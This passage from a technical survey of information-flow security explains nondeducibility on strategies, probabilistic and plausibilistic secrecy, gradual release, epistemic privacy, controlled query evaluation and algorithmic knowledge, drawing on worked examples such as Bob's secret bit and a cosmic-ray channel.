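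The sender need not be malicious, or even aware of sending anything. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, describe an example by David Sands in which a customer gives a website her credit card number. The site offers her a discount code, which is her card number, encrypted. When she enters the code to claim the discount, the site decrypts it and sends the number to someone else. If the card number is a single bit x and the key is a random bit k, the code is k ⊕ x, and the other person receives k ⊕ (k ⊕ x) = x. But whatever that person receives is compatible with any card number and any code she might have entered. A proof that her inputs are secret, in the sense of generalized noninterference, would therefore be correct, but it would not stop the other person from receiving her card number when she enters the code she was given.

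### Keeping the sender's protocol secret

Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was to protect the rule Bob uses to choose his inputs. This rule, called a *protocol*, is a function that takes his inputs and outputs so far and returns his next input. A system satisfies *nondeducibility on strategies* if Alice can never rule out any protocol that Bob could be following. Formally, for every trace τ in the system and every such protocol H, there must be a trace τ′ consistent with H such that A(τ′) = A(τ).

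The exclusive-or system fails this test. One of Bob's possible protocols is to send zeros by entering whatever bit he has just seen. If Alice sees a 1 after the first step, she knows he isn't following that protocol.

If the system instead shows Bob each random bit only after he has entered his own bit, we can construct a suitable trace one step at a time for any protocol and any sequence of outputs to Alice. Bob's protocol and his history determine his next input, and then we choose the random bit that gives Alice the required output. In the original order this construction is circular, because the random bit we need depends on Bob's input, which depends on that bit.

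| When Bob sees the random bit | Separability | Generalized noninterference | Nondeducibility on strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| After entering his own bit | fails | holds | holds |
| Before entering his own bit | fails | holds | fails |

Only nondeducibility on strategies distinguishes the safe order from the unsafe one. Separability fails in both, because Bob's inputs and outputs together determine what Alice sees. Halpern and Petride prove that separability implies nondeducibility on strategies. Under separability, Bob's side of any trace generated by a protocol H can be combined with whatever Alice has seen. The combined trace is still consistent with H, because H depends only on Bob's side.

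Halpern and O'Neill attribute the failure of generalized noninterference here to the assumption that inputs and outputs capture everything relevant about Bob. The exclusive-or system supports this. If Bob always enters some string fixed in advance and ignores the bits he sees, Alice can never rule out any string. If he instead always encodes a message by the method above, as he and Alice have agreed, she reads every bit of it after the first step. Yet both systems contain the same traces, since any combination of random bits and inputs can arise in either, so no condition on the traces alone can distinguish them. Halpern and Petride avoid the problem by assuming that different sets of protocols always generate different sets of traces.

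The traces leave out Bob's protocol, which is part of what he knows. In the runs framework, we can include it in his local state. If f is the function that returns this protocol, then nondeducibility on strategies is synchronous f-secrecy, so it is not a new condition.

It also shows most clearly why "Alice learns nothing" and "no information flows" can be the same condition. Let T(H) be the set of views Alice could have if Bob follows the protocol H. If her view is t, she can't rule out H exactly when t is in T(H). So she can never rule out any protocol exactly when every view she could ever have is in T(H) for every H. This means that T(H) is the same set for every H, so Bob's choice of protocol makes no difference to which views Alice could have. O'Neill and colleagues define noninterference for interactive programs this way, and describe their definition as an instance of both nondeducibility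 on strategies and Halpern and O'Neill's secrecy.

Secrecy requires that Bob's input not change the set of things Alice might see, but his input can still affect what she actually sees. When Bob sees the random bit too late, his input affects Alice's screen in every run, because she would have seen the opposite bit if he had entered the opposite bit. He tells her nothing by this, since she doesn't know the random bit.

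Protocols matter only when users interact with a program whose outputs they can't predict. Clark and Hunt prove that if a deterministic program protects input streams fixed in advance, it also protects every protocol. They explain that a user with sufficient clearance can, in principle, predict all of a deterministic program's outputs, so they gain nothing by waiting to see them before choosing inputs.

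### A correlation that secrecy allows

The match is less close in asynchronous systems, where events happen one at a time and Alice notices only her own. *Asynchronous separability* requires that every interleaving of Alice's events from one trace with Bob's events from another is also a possible trace. Halpern and O'Neill show that this implies total secrecy (Proposition 6.8), but the converse fails.

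In their counterexample, the only output Alice can receive is, say, a beep. Her terminal beeps at most once, and never after Bob has typed anything. Alice has no clock, and Bob can't hear the beep. If she has heard it, Bob may have typed any amount since, and if she hasn't, he may have typed something or nothing. Either way, she can't rule out any of his states, so total secrecy holds. But asynchronous separability fails, because no trace has Bob typing before the beep.

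Before any beep, Alice knows that if Bob has typed anything, the beep will never come. This is not a local fact about Bob, because its truth can differ between runs that he can't tell apart. It is false in a run where the terminal beeped before he typed, and true in a run where he typed the same thing and the terminal never beeped. Halpern and O'Neill concede that Alice has, in a sense, learned something about Bob, and that their definitions don't protect this kind of information. They say they could not construct an example in which the leak is a problem.

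If Alice has a clock and hears the beep at three o'clock, she knows that Bob had typed nothing by three. When the model includes clocks, synchronous secrecy fails, so the definition detects this leak. It can miss the leak if the modeller leaves out a clock that the real Alice has. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) uses synchronous models to capture timing attacks, which most earlier work did not do.

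Total secrecy and asynchronous separability are equivalent if changing the order of Alice's events relative to Bob's always gives another possible trace (Proposition 6.9). The beep example violates this assumption because the order of events carries all the information.

### What the language of knowledge adds

If we want Alice to learn nothing about Bob's inputs or protocol, it makes little difference whether we state the requirement in terms of knowledge or noninterference, provided the model includes Bob's protocol and Alice's clock. The language of knowledge is more useful for other requirements.

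Trace conditions usually divide users into cleared and uncleared, but a knowledge-based definition lets us define an observer by any function of the global state. For instance, we can ask what Alice would know if she pooled her information with someone who had seen the coin.

The definitions so far depend only on what Alice considers possible. Halpern and O'Neill show that the same definitions work with probabilities in place of possibilities, and they fit Gray and Syverson's probabilistic version of nondeducibility on strategies into the same framework.

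Most importantly for defining honesty, knowledge-based definitions let us choose which facts the requirements cover. By Theorem 3.12, secrecy is a list of requirements of the form P_Alice φ, one for each relevant fact φ about Bob. Halpern and O'Neill suggest removing facts from the list when Alice may learn them. We can also reverse a requirement and demand K_Alice φ, so that Alice must come to know φ. Noninterference has no equally direct way to express this. Requiring that some information reach Alice doesn't specify what she should know when it does. In the exclusive-or system, she can learn Bob's message from a stream of bits in one model but learn nothing about his inputs from the same stream in another.

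## What if the observer never becomes certain but grows more confident?

The definitions of secrecy so far depend only on what Alice can rule out. If she considers something possible, it makes no difference how likely she thinks it is. Halpern and O'Neill use a small example to show how much information a system can leak while still satisfying such a definition.

Bob picks a word uniformly at random from a list of n words and types it. The system normally sends the word unchanged to Alice's terminal, but with a small probability ε, a cosmic ray strikes during transmission and Alice instead sees a random word from the same list, possibly Bob's. Bob doesn't find out what Alice sees. There are n runs without a cosmic ray, one for each word, and n² runs with one, one for each pair of words.

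Whatever Alice sees, Bob may have typed any word on the list, because a cosmic ray may have struck. Synchronous secrecy therefore holds. But Alice has very good reason to think that Bob typed the word on her screen. She sees the word x with probability 1/n, and the probability that Bob typed x and she sees x is (1 − ε)/n + ε/n². Dividing the second by the first gives

Pr(Bob typed x | Alice sees x) = 1 − ε + ε/n.

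For any other word y, the same method gives

Pr(Bob typed y | Alice sees x) = ε/n.

With 1,000 words and ε = 0.01, Alice's probabilities change as follows.

| | Before she sees a word | After she sees a word |
|---|---|---|
| Bob typed the word on her screen | 0.001 | 0.99001 |
| Bob typed some other particular word | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Synchronous secrecy would hold even if ε were one in a billion. It fails only if ε is exactly zero.

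McLean described this gap between nondeducibility and Shannon's stricter requirement of independence. Halpern and O'Neill close it by adding probabilities to their framework.

### Probabilities on runs and on points

One way to add probabilities is to assign them to runs. Let μ be a probability measure on the runs of a system, and assume that each information set has a positive probability of occurring in a run. As before, ℛ(U) is the set of runs that pass through a point in U. Agent j maintains *run-based probabilistic secrecy* with respect to i if, for all points (r, m), (r′, m′) and (r″, m″),

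μ(ℛ(𝒦ⱼ(r″, m″)) | ℛ(𝒦ᵢ(r, m))) = μ(ℛ(𝒦ⱼ(r″, m″)) | ℛ(𝒦ᵢ(r′, m′))).

The point (r″, m″) determines a state of j, and the other two points determine two states of the observer i. The probability that j is in that state at some time in the run must be the same whichever of the two states i is in. The cosmic-ray system violates this condition, because the probability that Bob types x is 0.99001 if Alice sees x and 0.00001 if she sees y.

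The other way is to give each agent, at each point, a probability measure on points. Write μ₍ᵣ,ₘ,ᵢ₎ for agent i's measure at (r, m). Agent j maintains *probabilistic synchronous secrecy* with respect to i if, for all runs r, r′ and r″ and every time m,

μ₍ᵣ,ₘ,ᵢ₎(𝒦ⱼ(r″, m) ∩ 𝒦ᵢ(r, m)) = μ₍ᵣ′,ₘ,ᵢ₎(𝒦ⱼ(r″, m) ∩ 𝒦ᵢ(r′, m)).

So, at any given time, the probability that i gives to each possible current state of j cannot depend on what i has seen.

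Halpern and O'Neill derive the second kind of probability from the first, using a construction from earlier work by Halpern and Tuttle. The probability Alice gives to a set of runs at some point is the probability of those runs, given that the actual run passes through her current information set. With this construction, the two definitions of probabilistic secrecy are equivalent if the system is synchronous and both agents have perfect recall (Proposition 4.8). This matches the earlier result for secrecy without probabilities.

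The construction works less well without clocks. Suppose Bob opens a file partway through a run while Alice's screen stays the same. The moments before and after he opens it are then in the same information set for Alice. Probabilities on runs determine how likely this run is, but not how far into it she is, so the fact "the file is open now" may have no probability for her. For this reason, a probabilistic version of total secrecy usually fails even in systems without clocks, and with clocks it fails for the reason given earlier.

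### Facts about Bob must keep the same probability

Secrecy without probabilities required Alice to consider every relevant fact about Bob possible. Theorem 4.9 gives the probabilistic counterpart. In a synchronous system, j maintains probabilistic synchronous secrecy with respect to i if and only if, under every interpretation, for each j-local fact φ and each time m, there is a constant σₘ such that

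Prᵢ(φ) = σₘ at (r, m) for every run r.

The constant can change with time. If Bob's file is more likely to be open later in the day, the definition allows Alice to infer this from her clock, as long as nothing else she sees affects her estimate. Probabilistic total secrecy requires the same constant at every point.

One direction of the theorem holds because a j-local fact φ is true exactly on a union of j's information sets. These sets don't overlap, so the probability of φ is the sum of their probabilities. Under secrecy, each term in the sum is the same whatever i has seen, and so is the total. For the converse, we choose an interpretation with a sentence that is true exactly when j is in one particular state. If, for each state we could choose, the probability of this sentence is the same whatever i has seen, the definition of secrecy is satisfied.

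Suppose 200 of the 1,000 words in the cosmic-ray example begin with a vowel. Alice initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to Bob's word beginning with a vowel. If the word on her screen begins with a vowel, this probability rises to 0.992, and otherwise it falls to 0.002. She never knows whether Bob's word begins with a vowel, but the probability she assigns depends heavily on what she sees.

The theorem still covers only local facts. In the example of Bob's secret bit, suppose the coin is fair and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Alice then gives each value a probability of 1/2 whatever her screen shows, so probabilistic secrecy holds. But the fact "if the coin came up heads, Bob's bit is 0" is not local to Bob, and Alice's probability for it does change. It starts at 3/4, then rises to 1 if she sees a 0 or falls to 1/2 if she sees a 1.

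### Independence and a common prior

Probabilistic secrecy compares the probabilities of Bob's state across the different things Alice might see, while Shannon compared the enemy's probabilities before and after intercepting a message. The two comparisons usually agree. At any given time in a synchronous system, each run belongs to exactly one of Alice's possible information sets. If Bob's state has the same probability c given each set, then its probability before Alice saw anything, which is the weighted average over the sets, is also c. Alice's state and Bob's are then statistically independent.

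Probabilistic secrecy is symmetric, like independence, only if the two agents' probabilities are related. Suppose Bob's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Alice thinks the coin is fair, but Bob thinks it lands heads with probability 0.9. Alice assigns probability 1/2 to each value of Bob's bit whatever she sees, so he maintains secrecy with respect to her. But Bob assigns probability 0.9 to her screen showing 0 if his bit is 0, and only 0.1 if his bit is 1, so her screen is not secret from him.

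The *common prior assumption*, which is standard in economics, excludes this. Under this assumption, all agents share a single probability measure on points, and each agent's probabilities come from conditioning that measure on the agent's information set. Secrecy of j with respect to i, secrecy of i with respect to j, and independence of their states are then equivalent (Proposition 4.6). For synchronous secrecy, the independence is conditional on the time.

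In a synchronous system with probabilities on its runs, agents who use the Halpern–Tuttle construction automatically have a common prior. When each run r has its own probability μ(r), we can define this prior by giving the point (r, m) probability μ(r)/2ᵐ⁺¹. Points at time 0 then get half the total probability, points at time 1 get a quarter, and so on, and the runs keep their relative probabilities at each time.

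Run-based probabilistic secrecy is also equivalent to independence if the system is synchronous or both agents have perfect recall (Proposition 4.7). Halpern and O'Neill's Example A.2 shows what can happen otherwise. Agent 1's state comes first in each pair below.

| Run | Probability | Time 0 | From time 1 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2/5 | (X, A) | (X, A) |
| r₂ | 1/5 | (X, B) | (Y, A) |
| r₃ | 2/5 | (Y, A) | (Y, A) |

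Agent 2 is in state A at some time in every run, but in state B only in r₂. Agent 1 is in state X in r₁ and r₂, and in state Y in r₂ and r₃. The probability of B is 1/3 and the probability of A is 1 whether agent 1 is in X or Y, so agent 2 maintains run-based probabilistic secrecy with respect to agent 1. Yet the overall probability of B is 1/5. The averaging argument fails because r₂ passes through both X and Y. Symmetry also fails, since the probability of X is 3/5 given A but 1 given B.

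Independence keeps Alice's probabilities unchanged, whether or not they were accurate, but even the slightest correlation violates it. Halpern and O'Neill suggest relaxing it by limiting mutual information, which measures how much one agent's state reveals about another's on average. In the cosmic-ray example with 1,000 words, Alice receives about 9.79 of the 9.97 bits needed to identify Bob's word. Differential privacy also sets a graded limit, on how much any one person's data can change the probability of an output.

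### When there is no prior

The calculations for the cosmic-ray example assumed that all words were equally likely. This is clearly wrong for ordinary English, and the right probabilities may depend on who is typing. As Halpern and O'Neill point out, a teenager wouldn't use words with the same frequencies as an adult. Often we have no good way to assign probabilities to such choices, especially if they include an attacker's choice of protocol.

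An *adversarial probability system* handles this by separating choices with known probabilities from those without. It divides the runs into cells, one for each way of making the choices without known probabilities, and gives each cell its own probability measure. It treats all the choices without known probabilities as made at the start, so it represents later decisions as an initial choice of protocol.

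In the cosmic-ray example, we can have one cell for each word. The cell for x contains the run where Bob types x and no cosmic ray strikes, with probability 1 − ε, and n runs where one strikes, each with probability ε/n. This assigns no probability to Bob typing x. Alternatively, we can have one cell for each type of speaker and use that type's word frequencies within the cell.

Secrecy in such a system must hold for every probability measure on the runs that agrees with the probabilities given within each cell. Halpern and O'Neill show that, instead of checking every such measure, we can check whether the observer gets any *evidence* about the initial choice.

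They introduce evidence with a coin that is either fair or double-headed. Suppose it lands heads 1,000 times in a row. This has a probability of 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ if it is fair, so it is extremely strong evidence for the double-headed coin. But it doesn't tell us how probable that coin is. If the prior probability is α, Bayes' rule gives a probability after the tosses of

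α / (α + (1 − α)/2¹⁰⁰⁰).

This is almost exactly 1 when α is one in a million, but only about 1/2 when α is 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. The strength of the evidence is the same in both cases, and we can calculate it without knowing α.

Agent i *obtains no evidence for the initial choice* if, for each of i's information sets and any two initial choices D and D′ that agree on i's own part,

μ_D(ℛ(𝒦ᵢ(r, m))) = μ_D′(ℛ(𝒦ᵢ(r, m))).

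Here the information set must be one that i can reach after making that part of the choice. The equation says that i is equally likely to see any given thing whatever the other agents chose. (As printed, Halpern and O'Neill's definition compares only choices under which i could have this information set. That would pass a system that simply showed Alice Bob's bit, because each screen would be possible under only one choice and there would be nothing to compare. Their proof of the theorem below compares all choices that agree on i's own part.)

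In the cosmic-ray example, Alice sees x with probability 0.99001 if Bob typed x and 0.00001 if he typed y. Seeing x is therefore evidence for x over y by a factor of 99,001, however often Bob uses each word. By contrast, in the example of Bob's bit and the fair coin, Alice sees a 0 with probability 1/2 whichever bit Bob has, so she gets no evidence about his bit, even if one value is much more common than the other.

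By Theorem 4.13, agent i obtains no evidence exactly when the other agents' initial choices are secret from i for every prior that makes i's own choice independent of theirs. The theorem assumes that the system is synchronous or that i has perfect recall. Without independence, i could learn about the others' choices just by making its own.

The main step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose Alice sees something that has the same probability q under every choice D that Bob could make. Then the probability of D given what she sees is

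q · Pr(D) / Σ q · Pr(D′) = Pr(D),

where the sum runs over all of his possible choices D′. Her probabilities stay the same for any prior. For the converse, pick a prior that gives every choice some positive probability. If Bob's choice is secret under this prior, it is independent of what Alice sees, so each thing she might see must be equally likely under all of his choices.

### Probabilistic noninterference

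In *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, Gray and Syverson (1998) had already used a condition of this kind to define security. They consider a trusted system that serves both cleared and uncleared programs, and assume that these programs may all be malicious and working together. They don't try to guard against disloyal users, who could more easily pass information outside the system.

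Bob stands for all the cleared programs and Alice for all the uncleared ones. Each has a protocol, which can now include random choices. The protocol gives the probability of each possible next input, given what that agent has seen and done. The system also has fixed probabilities for its outputs. At each step, Alice, Bob and the system choose independently, given what has happened so far. So once we know both protocols, we can multiply the probabilities of successive steps to get the probability of any finite sequence of events.

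*Probabilistic noninterference* requires that, for each protocol Alice could follow, the probability of each view she could have is the same whichever protocol Bob follows. By Theorem 6.11, this is equivalent to Alice obtaining no evidence about Bob's protocol. It is also equivalent to his protocol being secret from her, in both the run-based and the synchronous sense, for every prior that makes their protocols independent. The condition is stronger than nondeducibility on strategies, which required only that Bob's protocol not affect which views were possible for Alice.

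The difference appears if we add noise to the exclusive-or system, in which Bob sees each random bit before entering his own. Suppose the system replaces Alice's output with a fresh random bit with probability 0.01 at each step. Nondeducibility on strategies now holds, because noise could have produced any sequence of outputs under any protocol. But if Bob sends zeros by entering each bit he has just seen, Alice sees a 0 at each step with probability 0.995. If he ignores the bits he sees, the probability is 0.5. Twenty zeros in a row are nearly a million times more likely under the first protocol than under the second, so probabilistic noninterference fails.

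Gray and Syverson also express security as something Alice must know. Their *Formal Security Condition* requires, for every possible output b and every probability r, that at all times

Pr_Alice(Alice's next output is b) = r ⇒ K_Alice(Pr_Alice(Alice's next output is b) = r).

This condition can fail. The probability depends on the protocol Bob is actually using and what Alice has seen so far, but she knows something only if it is true for every protocol he could be using. In the exclusive-or system without noise, if Bob is sending zeros, Alice's next output is 0 with probability 1. But he might be ignoring the random bits, which would make the probability 1/2, so she doesn't know that it is 1 and the condition fails. If the system never shows Bob the random bits, Alice knows the probability is 1/2, because it is 1/2 whatever he does.

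Gray and Syverson report that this condition is equivalent in meaning to probabilistic noninterference. This is an unusual definition of secrecy because it requires the observer to know something. It also seems to leave Alice with no reason to use the system, since she must already know how likely each output is. They answer that Alice stands for all uncleared users together, including whoever entered the unclassified data, so one of these users can still learn a great deal from what another has entered. They concede that real systems are too complex to be perfectly secure in this sense and still function as intended, and they present the condition as an ideal.

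### One definition for different kinds of uncertainty

The definitions with and without probabilities lead to similar theorems with similar proofs. Halpern and O'Neill explain this with a *plausibility measure*, which assigns each set of possibilities a value from some partially ordered scale. Some pairs of values on the scale may not be comparable. The empty set gets the lowest value, ⊥, and the set of all possibilities gets the highest, ⊤. The only other rule is that a set is at least as plausible as each of its subsets.

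Each kind of uncertainty discussed so far fits this description:

- A probability measure is a plausibility measure with values between 0 and 1.
- For bare possibility, the empty set has the value 0 and every other set has the value 1.
- For a list of probability measures μ₁, …, μₙ, the plausibility of a set U is the list (μ₁(U), …, μₙ(U)). One set is at least as plausible as another if every measure in the list makes it at least as probable.

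*Plausibilistic secrecy* replaces probability with plausibility in the probabilistic definitions. The plausibility of each of Bob's states must not depend on what Alice sees.

If plausibility is just 1 for possible and 0 for impossible, this gives the original definitions. Each of Bob's states occurs at some point, and Alice must consider it possible there, so its value for her at that point is 1. If the value can't depend on what she sees, it must always be 1, so she can never rule the state out. If plausibility is instead a list of probabilities, one from each of several measures, it is constant exactly when every probability in the list is constant, so secrecy must hold for each measure separately.

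Many of the theorems need conditional plausibilities and two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, which replace addition and multiplication. For bare possibility, ⊕ takes the larger of two values and ⊗ takes the smaller. Most of the probabilistic proofs then work with little change. The proofs that secrecy is symmetric also require that a ⊗ b = b ⊗ a, which is always true of ordinary multiplication.

The general definition also allows scales between bare possibility and exact probability. Halpern and O'Neill suggest one with three levels: impossible, possible but very unlikely, and likely. In the cosmic-ray example, if Alice sees x, it is likely that Bob typed x and very unlikely that he typed y. If she sees y, the likelihoods are reversed. So secrecy fails, as it should, and we don't need a value for ε to show it.

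Such a coarse scale misses smaller leaks. Suppose Bob's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the coin that hides it lands heads 60% of the time. When Alice sees a 0, her probability that Bob has a 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Both values are still "possible and likely" on the three-level scale, so the system passes, but the probabilistic definition would reject it.

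## What if the observer may learn some facts, or has limited memory and reasoning?

The definitions so far require that Alice learn nothing about the protected part of Bob's state. Most useful systems can't meet this requirement. When a login screen rejects a password, the user learns that the correct password is a different one, and a company that publishes its average salary reveals a little about everyone's pay. The definitions also assume that Alice reasons perfectly and, in nearly every case, that she forgets nothing.

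### The starting states Alice cannot exclude

To say how much a program may reveal, we need a running record of what Alice has learned. Suppose a program starts with some public and some secret values in memory. Alice knows the program's text and the public values, and she sees every assignment to a public variable. Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Gradual Release*, define her *attacker knowledge* as the set of starting memories that could have led to what she has seen. If program c starts in memory m and Alice sees the events ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, this set is

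k(ℓ₁ … ℓₙ) = { m′ : m′ has the same public values as m, and c can produce ℓ₁ … ℓₙ from m′ }.

For example, if the program adds two secret numbers and Alice sees that the total is 10, the set contains (1, 9), (2, 8), (3, 7) and so on. The name is confusing because a larger set means Alice knows less.

In the runs framework, we can define Alice's local state as the public values and the list of events she has seen. Her attacker knowledge is the set of starting memories of all runs that pass through her information set. Since the list only grows, she has perfect recall, and this set of memories can shrink but never expand.

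Askarov and Sabelfeld prove that a program satisfies noninterference exactly when nothing Alice sees lets her exclude more starting memories than she could at the beginning. They count only memories from which the program eventually finishes, so their definition ignores anything Alice learns from the fact that it finishes.

Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, use a short program to show how much this can matter. It sets the public variable l to 0, loops forever if the secret h is 0, and otherwise sets l to 1. Alice learns that h is not 0 as soon as she sees the second assignment, although the value 1 tells her nothing further. The program violates noninterference if the definition counts leaks of this kind, and satisfies it if not. (Askarov and Myers also define a counterpart to attacker knowledge, *attacker impact*, which describes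 what an attacker can affect.)

### Gradual release

Askarov and Sabelfeld let the programmer mark the places where a program is meant to reveal something, using a command called "declassify". An assignment that uses this command is a *release event*. A program satisfies *gradual release* if Alice's set of possible starting memories stays the same at every other event:

k(ℓ₁ … ℓᵢ₋₁) = k(ℓ₁ … ℓᵢ) whenever ℓᵢ is not a release event.

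In the following program, h is a secret number from 0 to 3, and happens to be 3.

| Command | Alice sees | Values of h she cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| l := 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| l := declassify(h > 1) | true | 2, 3 |
| l := h | 3 | 3 |

The program violates gradual release at the last line, where Alice's set shrinks without a declassify command. It would pass if the last line were "l := declassify(h)". It would also pass if the last line showed her again, without declassifying, that h is greater than 1, because she would learn nothing new.

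Askarov and Myers use "release event" differently, to mean any event at which Alice's set shrinks, whether or not the programmer intended it. Gradual release then requires every release event to be intended, if we ignore programs that may not finish. A program with no declassify commands has no intended release events, so for it gradual release is the same as noninterference.

The decision to release something can give information away. For example, a program might declassify h₁ only if another secret, h, is not 0. If the program ends without showing Alice anything, she can infer that h is 0. Gradual release therefore rejects this program, but accepts a version that first declassifies whether h is 0.

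Gradual release limits where in a program information can be released, but not how much. The program "l := declassify(h)" satisfies it however sensitive h is. Gradual release also doesn't restrict who controls the release. Askarov and Myers describe a service that declassifies new data if the request time is later than an embargo time, and returns old data otherwise. If requesters enter the time themselves, anyone can get the new data early by entering a false time. The service still satisfies gradual release, because the data comes out only through a declassify command.

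### Saying which facts Alice may learn

Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic (2011), in *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security*, write policies of this kind as formulas about knowledge. In their model Alice sees only a program's outputs. Let init_l(v) mean that the public variables started with the values v, and init_h(u) that the secret variables started with the values u. G means "now and at all later times". Noninterference is then

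G ∀v ( init_l(v) → ∀u P_Alice( init_l(v) ∧ init_h(u) ) ).

So whatever the outputs so far, Alice considers every combination of secret values possible, together with the actual public values. (Balliu and colleagues write L for the operator P.)

To permit a release, we choose a question φ about the starting values whose answer Alice may learn. She must still be unable to tell apart any two secrets that give φ the same answer:

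G ∀v ∀u ( init_l(v) ∧ init_h(u) → ∀u′ ( φ(v, u) = φ(v, u′) → P_Alice( init_l(v) ∧ init_h(u′) ) ) ).

Here u stands for the actual secret values and u′ for any other values that give φ the same answer. If φ has the same answer for all values, the condition reduces to noninterference.

Balliu and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs 1 if h is 0 and 2 otherwise. It violates noninterference. If φ is the statement that h is 0, the program is secure, because all nonzero values produce the same output. But if φ is the statement that h is at least 0, the program is insecure, because Alice can tell 0 from 1 even though φ is true for both.

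We can treat Bob's bit and the coin in the same way, as two secret starting values. Alice's screen then violates noninterference, because it always rules out two of the four combinations. The screen satisfies the second formula if φ is the statement that the combination is one of the two that put a 0 on her screen.

Halpern and O'Neill suggest removing permitted facts from the list of things Alice must not know. The consequences of those facts must be removed too. For example, if she may learn that h is 0, she will also know that h is even and that it is less than 5. The formula handles this automatically because it compares whole starting states.

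None of these security conditions uses the operator K. Balliu and colleagues put this down to their focus on confidentiality, which only requires Alice to keep considering things possible. One of their illustrations does go the other way. If F means "now or at some later time", the formula

∃v F K_Alice init_x(v)

requires that Alice's observations eventually reveal the starting value of x.

### When confidence may fall but not rise

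These formulas ignore probability. The probabilistic definitions of secrecy require Alice's confidence in a protected fact not to change, which for some secrets is stricter than anyone wants. For example, a patient who hides a diagnosis usually doesn't mind if others become more confident that he is well.

*Epistemic privacy* is a one-sided condition for this situation. It is meant for auditors who look back at a database's past answers and ask whether any of them could have breached someone's privacy. A fact A remains private when a user learns B if

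Pr(A | B) ≤ Pr(A)

for every prior the user might have had. Confidence in A may fall, but it may not rise.

A little algebra shows how demanding this is. Let w, x, y and z be the user's prior probabilities for the four possible cases:

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | w | x |
| A false | y | z |

The condition says that w/(w + y) ≤ w + x. Multiplying out, and using the fact that the four probabilities add up to 1, turns this into

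wz ≤ xy.

If we assume nothing about the user's prior, it may give positive probability to w and z and none to x and y, which violates the inequality. To rule this out, case w or case z must be impossible. So B is safe for all users only if B contradicts A or is true whenever A is false.

Statements of the form "if A, then C" belong to the second kind. Let A be "Bob's bit is 0" and let B be "if Bob's bit is 0, the coin came up heads". Before her screen shows anything, Alice considers all four runs equally likely. Learning B rules out run b, where the bit is 0 and the coin landed tails. Her probability for A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so A remains private. Her probability that the bit is 1 rises to 2/3, so that fact is no longer private. Protecting a fact but not its opposite therefore suits a diagnosis better than a bit, since either value of a bit may be sensitive.

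If the actual run is a, then A and B are both true, and a true statement has made Alice less confident of a true fact. Epistemic privacy allows this because it counts only gains in confidence as harm.

The condition is easier to satisfy if we can assume something about users' priors. Without assumptions, telling a user that Carol is ill might breach Bob's privacy, because the user might think that Carol and Bob always fall ill together. If the user treats the two patients' records as independent, the disclosure can't breach Bob's privacy. For some families of priors, no efficient algorithm can test the condition unless P = NP, but practical algorithms exist for priors that treat records as independent.

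### Refusing and lying

An auditor finds a breach after it has happened, but a database could check each query before answering it. With the method in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies*, the database keeps a probability distribution for what the person asking believes about the secret, and refuses to answer if she would learn too much from the answer. But she may also learn something from the refusal.

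A presentation of the same work uses somebody's age as the secret, and proposes refusing to answer a question if the answer would lead the person asking to give the true age a probability above 0.15. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be any age from 21 to 40, and asks whether he is 25 or younger. "Yes" would leave five ages with a probability of 0.2 each, which is above the limit. "No" would leave fifteen, with about 0.067 each. If the database refuses only when the true answer would break the limit, it refuses exactly when Bob is 25 or younger, so a refusal means "yes". To avoid this, the database can consider every age Bob might be, and refuse if the true answer for any of those ages would break the limit. It then refuses Alice's question whatever Bob's age is, even if the true answer would have been harmless.

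*Controlled query evaluation* applies similar checks to protected facts. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* describes its aim as answering queries as fully as confidentiality allows. In a simple version, the database keeps a log of what Alice knew at the start and everything it has told her since. If the true answer to her next question, combined with the log, would imply a protected fact, the database either refuses to answer or gives a false answer.

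A database that lies to protect secrets must also keep its lies from being discovered. Suppose Bob's illness and his arrest are both protected, and Alice knows that one or the other explains his absence from work. If the database denies both, she will realise that it has lied. To prevent this, the database must also protect the fact that at least one of the two is true, and deny it if she asks. If she already knew that fact before her first question, lying alone can't protect both secrets, and at some point the database has to refuse to answer.

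Now suppose Alice asks only whether Bob is ill, and the database always says "no". She gets the same answer whether or not he is ill, so the answer doesn't rule out either possibility or give her reason to change her probabilities. His health is therefore secret from her by every definition so far, including noninterference and probabilistic secrecy. The same would be true if the database always refused to answer.

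The two databases may still affect Alice very differently. If she knows that the database always says "no", the answer is as uninformative as a refusal. If she believes the answer and Bob is ill, she believes something false. A system can thus meet a secrecy requirement by deceiving the observer. Her information sets won't show the deception, because we compute them as if she knew how the database chooses its answers.

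### An observer who cannot do the computation

The operator K also credits Alice with every conclusion that follows from her information, however long it would take her to reach it. Fagin and colleagues define a more modest notion, *algorithmic knowledge*. Alice's local state now contains some data d and an algorithm A, which takes a fact φ and the data and answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". She algorithmically knows φ, written X_Alice φ, if

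A(φ, d) = "yes".

The algorithm is sound if it never returns "yes" for a fact that Alice doesn't know in the original sense, or "no" for one that she does. With a sound algorithm, X_Alice φ implies K_Alice φ, so whatever she algorithmically knows is true. But she might not algorithmically know all its consequences, since the algorithm may return "yes" for φ and for φ ⇒ ψ, but "don't know" for ψ.

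Suppose Bob encrypts a message with a public key and Alice intercepts the result. Only one message could have produced this ciphertext under this key, so the message is the same at every point in her information set. By the definition of K she knows what it says, and secrecy fails. Now let her algorithm try every decryption key she holds. If she has none that works, it answers "don't know", and she doesn't algorithmically know the message. If Bob later publishes the decryption key, she does. (Askarov and Sabelfeld use the same idea to represent the declassify command, as encrypting a value with a fresh key and then releasing the key at once.)

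The coin protects Bob's bit in a stronger sense, because no algorithm could work out the bit from what Alice has seen.

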